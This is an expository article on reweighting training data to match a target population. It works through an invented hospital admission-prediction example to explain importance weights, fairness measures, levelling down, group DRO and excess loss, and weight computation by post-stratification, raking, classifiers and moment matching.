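# Reweighting training data to match a target population: effects on bias and subgroup performance

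## What reweighting is and how subgroup gaps are measured

Reweighting is a way of training a predictive model on data whose mix of people differs from the mix the model will serve. Each record gets a sample weight, a number that multiplies its contribution to the training objective. A record with weight 3 counts as much as three identical records, and one with weight 0.5 counts as half a record. Reweighting neither changes the records nor adds new ones. People use it for two aims that are easily confused, making the training data represent a particular population and making the model work about equally well for the groups within that population. Under conditions set out below, the weights achieve the first aim almost by arithmetic, but whether they help with the second depends on the data and the model.

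The example used throughout is invented. A hospital network wants to predict which patients will need an emergency admission within a year. It has 10,000 patient records, of which 800, or 8%, belong to people aged 65 or over. In the population the network serves, 25% of people are 65 or over.

### From average loss to weighted loss

Training a model usually means minimising an average. A loss function scores how far a prediction lies from the recorded outcome, for instance by squaring the difference. Ideally one would minimise the expected loss over everyone the model will ever meet, but, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out, that would require having seen all possible patients. Training therefore minimises the average over the n records at hand:

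L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ holds the features of patient i (age, diagnoses, test results), yᵢ is the outcome and ℓ is the loss. The substitution is sound if future patients come from the same population as the records, but in the hospital example they do not. The average weights the older patients' mean loss by 0.08 and the younger patients' by 0.92. A change to the model that lowers the younger group's mean loss by 0.01 and raises the older group's by 0.10 therefore counts as an improvement, because it subtracts 0.0092 from the average and adds only 0.0080. With the population's real shares, the same change would add three times as much loss as it removed.

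The weighted version puts a sample weight wᵢ in front of each loss:

L_w(f) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each record from group g gets the weight q_g/p_g, where q_g is the group's share in the target distribution (the mix the weighted data should have) and p_g is its share in the sample. Older patients get a weight of 0.25/0.08 = 3.125 and younger patients 0.75/0.92 ≈ 0.815. The 800 older records then have a total weight of 2,500 and the 9,200 younger ones 7,500, so the total is still 10,000 and the age mix matches the population's.

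Why this works takes one line of algebra. Hold the model f fixed and write L_g(f) for its expected loss on people from group g. A fraction p_g of the records comes from that group, and each of them carries the weight q_g/p_g. The expected value of the weighted loss is therefore

Σ_g p_g × (q_g/p_g) × L_g(f) = Σ_g q_g × L_g(f)

The sample shares cancel, leaving the loss the model would have in a population with shares q_g. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the population loss in this form and note that the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of it, leaving aside any regularisation term (a penalty on complicated models). Suppose the mean loss is 0.60 for older patients and 0.30 for younger ones. The unweighted average is 0.324, while the weighted average is 0.375, which is the loss the model would have in the target population. The q_g need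 not describe a real population. Hsu (2023), in *Balanced error rate*, derives the same identity for a target made up of two groups in equal shares.

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many samples, but a single estimate can be far from the true value when a few records have very large weights.

The identity also rests on two conditions. First, features and outcomes must have the same joint distribution within each group in the sample as in the target. Hsu uses this assumption in the last step of the derivation. If the 800 older patients are mostly those fit enough to travel to a clinic, a weight of 3.125 makes the age shares match the target, but the older quarter of the weighted dataset still consists mostly of fit, mobile people. Second, every group in the target must appear in the sample, since otherwise p_g is zero and the ratio is undefined. Dockès and colleagues give the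 example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no set of weights can make representative of both sexes. A group that appears in the sample but not in the target causes no problem, because it gets a weight of zero.

### Survey sampling and covariate shift

Survey statisticians had this idea long before machine learning. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman on stratified sampling, which divides a population into strata and samples each at its own rate. Neyman weighted every sampled case by the inverse of its stratum's sampling rate. Horvitz and Thompson generalised the rule in 1952. Under their version, a person with probability π of entering the sample gets the weight 1/π and so represents 1/π people. Everyone in the population must have a nonzero chance of selection, which is the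 survey form of the requirement that no target group be absent from the training data.

The two methods give the same weights up to a constant factor. If the hospital network serves a million people, each older record represents 250,000/800 = 312.5 of them and each younger record represents 750,000/9,200 ≈ 81.5. Dividing both by 100, the ratio of population size to sample size, gives the earlier weights of 3.125 and 0.815. A survey designer knows the selection probabilities because they chose them, but nobody chose who would end up in the hospital's records, so the hospital weights depend on the assumption that older patients in the data resemble older patients outside it.

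Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the method to prediction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift, the features have a different distribution in the sample than in the population, but the probability of the outcome given the features is the same. Shimodaira's weight is the density of a person's features in the population divided by their density in the sample. If only the group shares differ, the distribution of features within each group cancels, and the weight is again q_g/p_g.

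A less-quoted part of Shimodaira's result is that the best weight depends on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between features and outcome. The density ratio is best in large samples when the model is misspecified, but equal weights are best when it is correctly specified. The founding paper therefore already gave a reason to expect that reweighting would sometimes be useless or harmful. The ratio, which machine-learning authors call an importance weight, remains the standard correction, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still takes it as the starting point. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as unbiased and free of tuning parameters, and lists numerical instability as its drawback.

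### Three things "bias" can mean

Discussions of reweighting often go wrong over one word. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call "biased" an overloaded term and take it apart. Applied to the hospital example, it could refer to any of these:

- an unrepresentative sample: 8% of the records come from older patients, against 25% of the population;
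- unequal errors: the model misses a larger share of the older patients who will need admission than of the younger ones;
- wrongly recorded outcomes: the records omit admissions to other hospitals, say, and older patients more often go elsewhere.

Weights of the form q_g/p_g correct the unrepresentative sample, given the two conditions. Unequal errors may or may not follow from it. Older patients may have several illnesses at once and be harder to predict at any sample size, in which case a perfectly representative dataset would still yield a worse model for them. As for wrongly recorded outcomes, a weight multiplies the error along with everything else in the record. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of criminal-justice data that measure crime by re-arrest: if police re-arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group looks more criminal in the data, however many of its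 members the data include. They also point to societal bias, where the data are representative and accurate and the world they describe is unjust. (The "unbiased" of the weighted-loss identity is yet another usage. It describes an estimator, and has no bearing on whether anyone is treated fairly.)

### Performance and fairness measures

Common measures of unequal errors can give conflicting results, so the choice of measure matters. Suppose the model gives each patient a probability of emergency admission, and the hospital flags everyone above some threshold for a follow-up call.

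Accuracy is the fraction of patients for whom the flag matches what later happened. It is easy to understand but can be nearly worthless for rare events. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, note that for a cancer affecting fewer than 1% of people, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is over 99% accurate. The false negative rate is the fraction of people who had the event that the model missed, and in medicine it is often the most important measure. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation the same weight. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often recommend a 10% threshold for this model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary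 advanced operations for each malignant tumour correctly flagged.

Two further measures, AUC and calibration, use the predicted probabilities directly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will go on to be admitted. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. AUC depends only on the ranking, so, as Van Calster and colleagues observe, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged but make the predictions absurd. Similarly, a model might have an excellent AUC among older patients but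 underestimate all their risks, and a single threshold would then miss many of them.

Demographic parity, by contrast, ignores outcomes. It holds when the hospital flags the same fraction of each group. If older people have more emergencies, parity between age groups would mean flagging too many young people or too few old people. Demographic parity makes more sense when the recorded outcome is unreliable, or when one decision, such as college admission or release before trial, is better for the person whatever the outcome.

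A subgroup gap is the difference in one of these measures between two groups, or between the best-served and worst-served groups when there are more than two. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, computes the gap as the maximum over groups minus the minimum and also reports worst-group accuracy.

Closing every gap at once is generally impossible, and Mitchell and colleagues review several proofs. One shows that a score calibrated within each group cannot also have equal averages across groups, both among people with the event and among people without it, unless the event is equally common in all groups or prediction is perfect. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of re-arrest, involved a conflict of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who were not re-arrested, the tool had wrongly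 labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developers answered that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same proportion of each race went on to be re-arrested. Both findings were correct, so a claim that reweighting "reduced the gap" is hard to interpret without knowing which gap was measured.

An overall figure also doesn't show what happened to each group. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), weighting reduced the underestimation of one group but introduced it in another, while overall accuracy barely changed.

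### Levelling down

Even when the right gap is measured correctly, it can narrow because results get worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. The table gives invented false negative rates for the hospital's original model and two possible replacements.

| Model | Missed per 100 older patients who needed admission | Missed per 100 younger patients who needed admission | Gap |
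|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Replacement A | 28 | 22 | 6 |
| Replacement B | 40 | 38 | 2 |

Anyone choosing by the gap alone would pick B, which helps nobody and misses nearly twice as many of the younger patients. Replacement A narrows the gap by 14 points, 12 from finding more of the older patients and two from missing more of the younger ones. Whether that trade is acceptable is a matter of judgement, but the older patients do gain from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do not help the worse-off group, such as the extra 18 missed patients under B. They also complain that fairness research usually reports only the last column, so readers cannot tell A's kind of change from B's.

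Such cases also occur with real data. On US census data, Tomar audited a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the population as a whole and in the worst-served group. It is not a form of reweighting, and the other methods in the audit, which included a weighting scheme, showed no comparable pattern. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta runs to comply with a legal settlement. It found that the system improved the official compliance figures but raised advertisers' costs, so that fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

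The evidence from Mittelstadt and colleagues on reweighting itself is more ambiguous. They ran a published code sample that reweights data before training, and the gap between men and women closed because results improved for women and got worse for men. They leave open whether results for women could have improved without making results for men worse.

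## Choosing the target distribution

The formula q_g/p_g turns a target into weights, but someone has to choose the target. Rolf and colleagues show that any set of group weights implies a target in which each group's share is proportional to its weight times its share of the sample. Unweighted training therefore also has a target, the sample itself, in which older patients have an 8% share. An analyst who doubles the older patients' weight on intuition has set their target share at 14.8%.

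Most people choose among four targets: the shares of the people who will get the predictions, the shares of the general population, equal shares for every group, and shares that the training procedure sets for itself according to which group is doing worst. (A target can also fix how common the outcome is within each group, as some fairness methods do.)

### What each target optimises

A deliberately crude model makes the differences visible. Suppose the hospital must choose one length for all its follow-up calls, so that the model can predict only a single number. Younger patients need 10 minutes and older ones 20, and the loss is the squared difference between the length of the call and the time the patient needs. If older patients have the share q in the target, a call of c minutes has the weighted loss

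(1 − q)(c − 10)² + q(c − 20)²

The best c is the weighted average of the values the two groups need, 10 + 10q. In the table, a group's excess error is its squared error minus the lowest error it could have with its own model, which is zero here. The last column averages the two groups' excess errors, weighted by their real shares of the population, 75% and 25%.

| Target | Share of older patients | Prediction | Excess error, younger | Excess error, older | Population average |
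|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's own shares | 8% | 10.8 | 0.64 | 84.64 | 21.64 |
| Population shares | 25% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 18.75 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Weighting to the population's shares instead of the sample's lowers the average population loss from 21.64 to 18.75, the lowest any single prediction can achieve. It does not guarantee more equal performance across groups. The gap between the groups' excess errors shrinks here, from 84 to 50, but only because the sample has too few older patients. If they had made up 40% of the records, unweighted training would have given a prediction of 14 minutes, with excess errors of 16 and 36, and weighting to the population would have widened the gap from 20 to 50.

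Equal shares close the gap completely in this example. The older patients' error falls from 84.64 to 25, but the average population loss rises to 25, which is worse than with no weighting.

As q rises from 0 to 1, the call lengthens from 10 minutes to 20. This range includes every compromise worth considering, because a call shorter than 10 minutes or longer than 20 would be worse for both groups. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove a general version of this in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They call a model efficient if no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a similarly well-behaved family of models, they show that every efficient model minimises the weighted loss for some target. Choosing a target therefore means choosing a trade-off between groups, and the right one cannot be determined from the training data.

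### The people who will get the predictions

The usual advice is to match the people on whom the model will be used. Dockès and colleagues define the target data this way, with new visitors to a hospital as their example. EU law similarly requires datasets for high-risk AI systems to have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used (European Commission, *Article 10*), though it doesn't prescribe weighting or any particular shares. The argument for this target is that it minimises the error the model will make in use, with each prediction counting once. Each person then counts equally, and each group counts in proportion to its size.

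The hospital's 25% describes everyone the network serves, but the people who get predictions may be a different group. If the network runs the model only on patients leaving a ward, and 40% of those are 65 or over, the right weights are 5 and 0.65 instead of 3.125 and 0.815. Figures for the general population are much easier to find than those for patients leaving a ward, so analysts often use them instead. Two recent studies examine what can happen when they do.

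In *Weight a Minute*, Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug trial in type 2 diabetes and weighted it to several populations, taking the distributions of age, sex, ethnicity and four cardiovascular conditions from real datasets. They wanted to estimate the drug's average effect on body weight among diabetes patients across many health systems, which was 8.72 percentage points in the simulation. The unweighted trial gave 8.20, too low by 0.52. Weighting the trial to all patients in those health systems, diabetic or not, gave 6.57, too low by 2.15. Weighting it to the US census, which doesn't record diagnoses, gave 7.57, too low by 1.15. Weighting it to a registry of mostly cardiology patients gave an estimate that was too high by 0.63.

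The patients' ages and diagnoses explain these errors. People in the trial were 62 years old on average, and 78% had high blood pressure. Among the diabetes patients of interest, the figures were 63 years and 77%, but among all patients they were 41 years and 24%. The trial population was already similar to its proper target, and weighting made it less similar. When Stewart and colleagues made the drug equally effective for everyone, they got the same result with every target.

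This study examines a causal effect, and only part of it applies to prediction. An average effect is one number for a whole population, so it changes with the mix of people when the effect differs between them. A predictive model makes a separate prediction for each patient, and a flexible model may make much the same predictions under either target. The simulation also didn't measure errors by group. In prediction too, though, weighting reproduces whatever population the analyst supplies, with no check on whether it is the right one. The result applies most directly to a model's average error, which is also one number for a whole population.

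The other study, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou multiplied the number of adults in each combination of age and education by an estimated rate of use, and took the resulting mix as the target. Weighting to census totals, as survey researchers routinely do with online samples, would have pulled the respondents towards the profile of people who use no assistant, because use rises with education and falls with age. The hospital could likewise build its target by multiplying population counts by admission rates.

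Zou also weighted the sample to census totals for comparison. Four main estimates differed from those under the preferred weights by an average of 3.6 percentage points, whereas the unweighted estimates differed by only 0.6. For example, the share of respondents who mainly use ChatGPT was 52% with the census totals and 58% with the preferred weights. The census totals also reduced the sample's precision to that of about 620 equally weighted respondents, compared with about 1,800 under the preferred weights. Because the true figures are unknown, the 3.6-point difference shows how much the choice of target matters, not how wrong the census totals are. The case against those totals rests on the argument about who was in the sample, which seems hard to dispute.

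General-population shares are still a reasonable choice when a service is meant for everyone or when its users are not yet known. There is also a moral argument for them. If few older people come to a clinic because it is hard to reach, a target based on current patients reflects that barrier, and the model may perform worst for the people the hospital ought to be reaching. The drawback is that a general-population target also counts people who will never get a prediction, which leaves less weight for those who will.

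Both targets give small groups little influence. If a group makes up 2% of users, its errors get 2% of the weight, so a model can serve that group badly without much effect on the average. Group shares also go out of date. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about patients grouped by the medical tests they have had. The sizes of those groups reflect what doctors happened to order when the hospital collected the data, and clinical practice changes.

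### Equal shares

An equal-share target gives each group the same total weight, whatever its size. It suits a developer who has promised that a product works for every group, or a regulator who will judge it group by group. In the hospital's data, the weights become 6.25 for older patients and 0.54 for younger ones. Relative to the groups' shares of the population, an error on an older patient counts three times as much as an error on a younger one. A younger patient could fairly ask why, and the justification would have to be that groups have claims beyond the combined claims of their members.

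That answer depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If we split the older patients into those aged 65 to 79 and those aged 80 and over, equal shares give older people two thirds of the target instead of half. The follow-up call lengthens from 15 minutes to 16.7, although no patient's needs have changed. Choosing whether to weight by age, income or something else raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

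Equal shares also don't guarantee equal results. The groups in the example tie at 25 because there are only two of them and they have the same kind of loss. With three groups that need 10, 12 and 20 minutes, the equal-share prediction is 14 and the excess errors are 16, 4 and 36. Predicting 15 minutes would be better for the worst-served group, with excess errors of 25, 9 and 25. Martinez and colleagues give a two-group example in which one group's outcomes are noisier and neither ordinary training nor equal shares finds the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Extreme weights also reduce precision, and equal shares tend to require them when a group is small.

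Balancing groups in the training data can bring only slight gains in practice. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained models on hospital records for five tasks, including predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. In one method, they trained the model on equal numbers of patients from each group, but this rarely improved on ordinary training. One exception was the model of hospital deaths, where the calibration error for Black patients fell by 0.0035 from 0.0065.

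### Shares set by the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't fix the shares in advance. It looks for the model whose worst group does as well as possible:

min_f max_g L_g(f)

L_g(f) is again the model's average loss in group g. The same problem can be written with target shares:

min_f max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(f)

Here q ranges over every possible set of shares, meaning non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the worst possible target consists entirely of the worst-served group.

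Each form corresponds to an argument for the method. With the shares written out, group DRO protects against an unknown mix of users, because the average loss cannot exceed the worst group's loss whatever the mix turns out to be. The other argument is about justice, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls the objective the Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. The method gives weight only to the worst-served group until another group does equally badly.

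Group DRO may seem to do away with the target, but for convex losses there is one hidden inside it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove that under mild conditions some fixed set of shares exists for which the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary weighted loss. The follow-up calls show where those shares come from. Group DRO picks 15 minutes, because a shorter call would raise the older patients' loss above 25 and a longer one would do the same to the younger patients. For 15 to be the lowest point of a weighted loss as well, the pull from the two groups must cancel:

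q_younger × 2(15 − 10) = q_older × 2(20 − 15)

Both shares must therefore be one half. In general, only groups tied for the highest loss get any weight, in proportions that make their weighted gradients cancel. These implied weights depend on the solution, so they cannot be calculated from the group sizes beforehand.

Sagawa and colleagues' training procedure for group DRO adjusts the groups' shares during training. It repeatedly raises the share of any group whose loss is high, then updates the model using the current shares. This adds less than 5% to the running time. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, there may be no fixed target that gives the same solution as group DRO. In a counterexample with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

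Group DRO does very well on some data. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and equal-share sampling, after tuning how strongly each model was discouraged from memorising its training data. Each group combined an outcome with another attribute. For example, blond men were one group in a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to recognise hair colour. Accuracy in the worst group on that task was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with equal shares and 88.9% with group DRO. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, equal shares did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Average accuracy under group DRO fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points across the three datasets tested.

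The main objection is that a group's loss can be high because the group is hard to predict, rather than because the model neglects it. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, split a group's squared loss into the excess error and a remainder that no model of the same kind can remove. Suppose the call length that older patients need has a mean of 20 minutes and a variance of 64, and the length that younger patients need has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. A 15-minute call now has a loss of 89 for older patients and 29 for younger ones, so group DRO lengthens it to 18 minutes, where both losses are 68. The younger patients' excess error is then 64 and the older patients' is 4, and the implied target is 80% older people.

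If the older patients' variance were 120, group DRO would choose 20 minutes and the younger patients would have no influence. The method can also work against the smaller group, even when people adopt it to help that group. If the younger patients' variance is 64 and the older patients' is 4, group DRO chooses 12 minutes. This implies a 20% share of older patients, which is less than their share of the population.

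*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. The experiment flipped the labels of a random 20% of one large group, which kept that group's loss above the others'. Group DRO ended up training on that group alone and gave no weight to the small group, which had clean labels.

Results from the hospital models of Pfohl and colleagues suggest that a milder form of the problem is common. With few exceptions, groups in which the outcome was more frequent had higher losses. About 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, against 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89, so comparing raw losses tends to single out older patients even if the model serves them well. Training with group DRO across age groups worsened several performance measures, particularly for the young. Across all five tasks, the method seldom beat ordinary training, even for the worst-served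 group. One plausible reason these results differ from those for the photographs is that the photograph models had learned a misleading shortcut, which new weights could discourage, while the hospital models had no such obvious fault.

A newer version of the method compares groups by excess loss:

min_f max_g [L_g(f) − L_g*]

L_g* is the lowest loss that a model of the same kind could reach for group g alone. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) credits Agarwal and Zhang with the idea of subtracting L_g* from each group's loss, and describes this as subtracting the group's intrinsic difficulty. In the follow-up calls example, this method gives 15 minutes, however noisy either group is. Under a fixed target, the subtraction would not change which model is best, because it only shifts the total loss by a constant.

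Konti and colleagues tried excess loss on three medical datasets and cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with other methods. Their system also shares information between groups in a new way, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the objective. In practice, L_g* is unknown. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training a separate model for each group and testing it on held-out patients, which is least reliable for small groups. If the estimate is too high, the group seems better served than it is and gets too little weight, so on most of their data they lower the estimate by a safety margin.

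Excess loss can also hide the effects of unfair treatment. Konti and colleagues prove that a group with more recorded tests can reach a loss at least as low as an otherwise identical group with fewer. If a hospital orders fewer tests for poorer patients, their lowest achievable loss may be higher for that reason alone. Their excess loss would still be low once the model predicted as well as their limited records allow. Raw loss would include the disadvantage, although reweighting cannot supply the missing tests.

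### Questions that settle the choice

Before arguing about targets, it is worth asking whether the model has to compromise between the groups at all. Martinez and colleagues work out the best prediction for any target, assuming unlimited data, a fully flexible model and either of two common losses. For a patient with features x, the predicted probability of the outcome y is

f(x) = Σ_g q_g p(x | g) p(y | x, g) / Σ_g q_g p(x | g)

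The term p(y | x, g) is the true probability of the outcome for people in group g with features x, and p(x | g) is how common those features are in that group. The prediction is therefore a weighted average of the groups' probabilities, and the target affects only the weights. If older and younger patients with the same features have the same risk, the target doesn't affect the prediction. It also has no effect if the group can be determined from the features, because only one group then contributes to the average. A hospital with plenty of data, a flexible model and age among the features should expect little effect from changing the target's age shares. The choice of target matters more when data are scarce, the model is simple, or the features omit something that separates the groups.

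If a compromise is unavoidable, the choice of target depends on who will receive the predictions and whether their group shares are known. If the hospital has a record of the patients on whom it will run the model, that record is a better source than the census. If it can only guess, it can train with two or three plausible mixes and see whether the predictions change. If they change a lot and the hospital really can't predict the future mix, group DRO becomes more attractive because it minimizes the loss in the worst-performing group.

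The choice of target also depends on whether an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. If it does, and the aim is to minimise total harm, the appropriate target is each group's share of users. A hospital that owes every group some minimum standard of care has a reason to give more weight to the worst-served group instead. Equal shares neither minimise total harm nor reliably protect the worst-served group. They are easiest to defend when there are few groups, their boundaries are undisputed, and someone has decided that each group should count the same.

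Anyone who prioritises the worst-served group has to find out why its loss is high. If the outcome is rare in one group and common in another, their raw losses may not be comparable. Excess loss, the amount by which a group's loss exceeds the lowest achievable for that group, is then a fairer measure, provided each group has enough records to estimate that minimum. If the loss is high because labels are wrong or tests are missing, group DRO will keep adding weight to records that lack the information needed for accurate predictions, and the hospital would do better to correct and complete the records.

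## Computing the weights

Weighting the hospital's records by age alone takes one division per age group. Most targets involve several characteristics, so the right method depends on what is known about the population. The available data might be a full cross-table, a separate total for each characteristic, a few averages, or individual records.

Some datasets come with weights. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey deliberately oversamples older adults and members of minority groups, and provides sampling weights to correct for this. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to keep such weights through every step of data preparation and to use them in the training loss. In the paper, a diabetes model trained with weights had an AUC of 0.830 on the weighted data, compared with 0.809 when trained without them, although the confidence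 intervals overlapped. On the unweighted sample, both versions scored 0.782. The hospital's records have no such weights, so the hospital has to compute its own.

### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification sorts people into cells and weights each cell by the same q_g/p_g rule. With age and income, the hospital has four cells: 2,300 younger low-income patients, 6,900 younger higher-income patients, 500 older low-income patients and 300 older higher-income patients. To weight them, the hospital needs the population's joint table, which gives the share of people in each cell, such as those who are both older and on a low income. Such tables rarely cover more than two or three characteristics.

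Suppose the hospital knows only that 25% of the population is older and 40% has a low income. For 10,000 weighted records, the targets are 2,500 older and 4,000 low-income patients. Raking works from these separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then adjusts the result to match the income totals, and repeats both steps until neither step changes the weights much.

| Step | Younger, low | Younger, higher | Older, low | Older, higher | All older | All low-income |
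|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,300 | 6,900 | 500 | 300 | 800 | 2,800 |
| Round 1, age | 1,875.0 | 5,625.0 | 1,562.5 | 937.5 | 2,500 | 3,437.5 |
| Round 1, income | 2,181.8 | 5,142.9 | 1,818.2 | 857.1 | 2,675.3 | 4,000 |
| Round 2, age | 2,234.0 | 5,266.0 | 1,699.0 | 801.0 | 2,500 | 3,933.1 |
| Round 2, income | 2,272.1 | 5,207.9 | 1,727.9 | 792.1 | 2,520.1 | 4,000 |
| Final values | 2,283.9 | 5,216.1 | 1,716.1 | 783.9 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

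The first age step applies the earlier age weights, 3.125 for older patients and 0.815 for younger ones. The low-income total is then 3,437.5, so the income step multiplies low-income weights by 4,000/3,437.5 ≈ 1.164 and higher-income weights by 6,000/6,562.5 ≈ 0.914. Because low incomes are more common among older patients, this step also raises the older total to 2,675, which is 175 above its target. The second round's age step removes this excess, and its income step creates a new one of only 20.

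An analyst who stops after one round gets the income total exactly right and an older share of 26.8%. Had income come first, the age total would have been exact instead. This is one way raking can be sensitive to the order of the variables, a weakness that Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) warn about in *balance*, their guide to Meta's weighting package. In this example, the order stops mattering if the rounds continue to convergence.

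A more serious limitation of raking is that it keeps the sample's association between age and income, no matter how many rounds are run, because each patient's final weight is an age factor times an income factor. In the records, the ratio of low-income to higher-income patients is five times as high among older people as among younger ones, both before and after raking. Suppose a census table showed that 13% of the population is older with a low income. The next table compares the weights from raking with those from post-stratification on this invented census table. The last column shows the result of assuming, without a joint table, that age and income are independent, so that 25% × 40% = 10% of people are older with a low income.

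| Cell | Raking | Post-stratification, census table | Post-stratification, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, low income | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Younger, higher income | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Older, low income | 3.43 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| Older, higher income | 2.61 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

All three columns match the age and income totals exactly, but raking gives older higher-income patients about two thirds of the weight they should have. It also makes the income mix within the older group less accurate. Low-income patients make up 62.5% of that group in the records and 68.6% after raking, while the census figure is 52%. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a single subgroup when joint data exist, which matters for anyone reweighting to improve a subgroup's results.

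Post-stratification is the better choice when the joint table exists and every cell has enough people. Raking is better when only separate totals for each characteristic are available, or when there are so many characteristics that the cells would be nearly empty. Both methods require continuous variables to be cut into bands first.

### Turning a classifier into weights

With individual records from the population, or from a good random sample of it, the hospital can avoid cells altogether. It pools those records with its own, marks which dataset each came from, and trains a classifier to predict the mark from characteristics that both datasets contain. If p(x) is the predicted probability that a person with characteristics x comes from the hospital's records, the weight is (1 − p(x))/p(x). By Bayes' rule,

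(1 − p(x)) / p(x) = (n_pop / n_sample) × f_pop(x) / f_sample(x)

where n_pop and n_sample are the sizes of the two datasets and f_pop and f_sample are the densities of the characteristics in each. The first ratio is the same for everyone, so what remains is the density ratio from Shimodaira's work on covariate shift.

Suppose the hospital obtains 10,000 population records that match the invented census table. They include 1,300 older low-income people, compared with 500 in the hospital's own data. An accurate classifier gives members of this cell a probability p(x) = 500/1,800 ≈ 0.278 of coming from the hospital. Their weight is (1 − p(x))/p(x) = 0.722/0.278 = 2.6, exactly as in post-stratification. Using 1/p(x) instead is an easy mistake, since survey weights are inverse probabilities. With pooled data, it would match the hospital's records to the pool rather than the population, and the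 older share would rise only to 16.5%.

A classifier has the advantage of handling dozens of characteristics, including continuous ones, but the quality of its weights depends on its model. A logistic regression with one term for age and one for income yields an age factor times an income factor, as raking does, but unlike raking it may not reproduce the population totals. Sarig and colleagues describe two ways to address this. Decision trees can pick up combinations of characteristics. The covariate balancing propensity score fits the logistic regression so that the weighted averages of the characteristics also match the population's, and it is preferable when the regression's form is in doubt.

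A classifier can also separate the datasets too well. If it gives a hospital patient a 1% chance of coming from the hospital, that patient gets a weight of 99. The *balance* package counters this with LASSO, a penalty that shrinks the model's coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It also trims the largest weights, which makes estimates more precise but adds some bias. LASSO keeps any characteristic that predicts who is in the records, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Characteristics unrelated to the outcome make the weights more variable without removing bias, so the analyst should leave them out by hand.

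### Matching averages

Moment matching skips the model of who is in the sample and asks directly for weights that make chosen averages agree. Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, set the problem out as follows:

minimise Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ)

subject to Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) = the population average of φ(x), with Σ wᵢ = 1 and no negative weights

The qᵢ are starting weights, usually equal, and φ(x) is the list of quantities to match. Of the weights that satisfy the conditions, the method picks those closest to the starting weights. If the list contains an indicator for being older and one for having a low income, the solution is the raked weights. Adding an indicator for being both gives post-stratification. The list could also include mean age in years or mean blood pressure. Matching those requires only published averages, so the method is useful when a health agency has released summary figures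 but no individual records.

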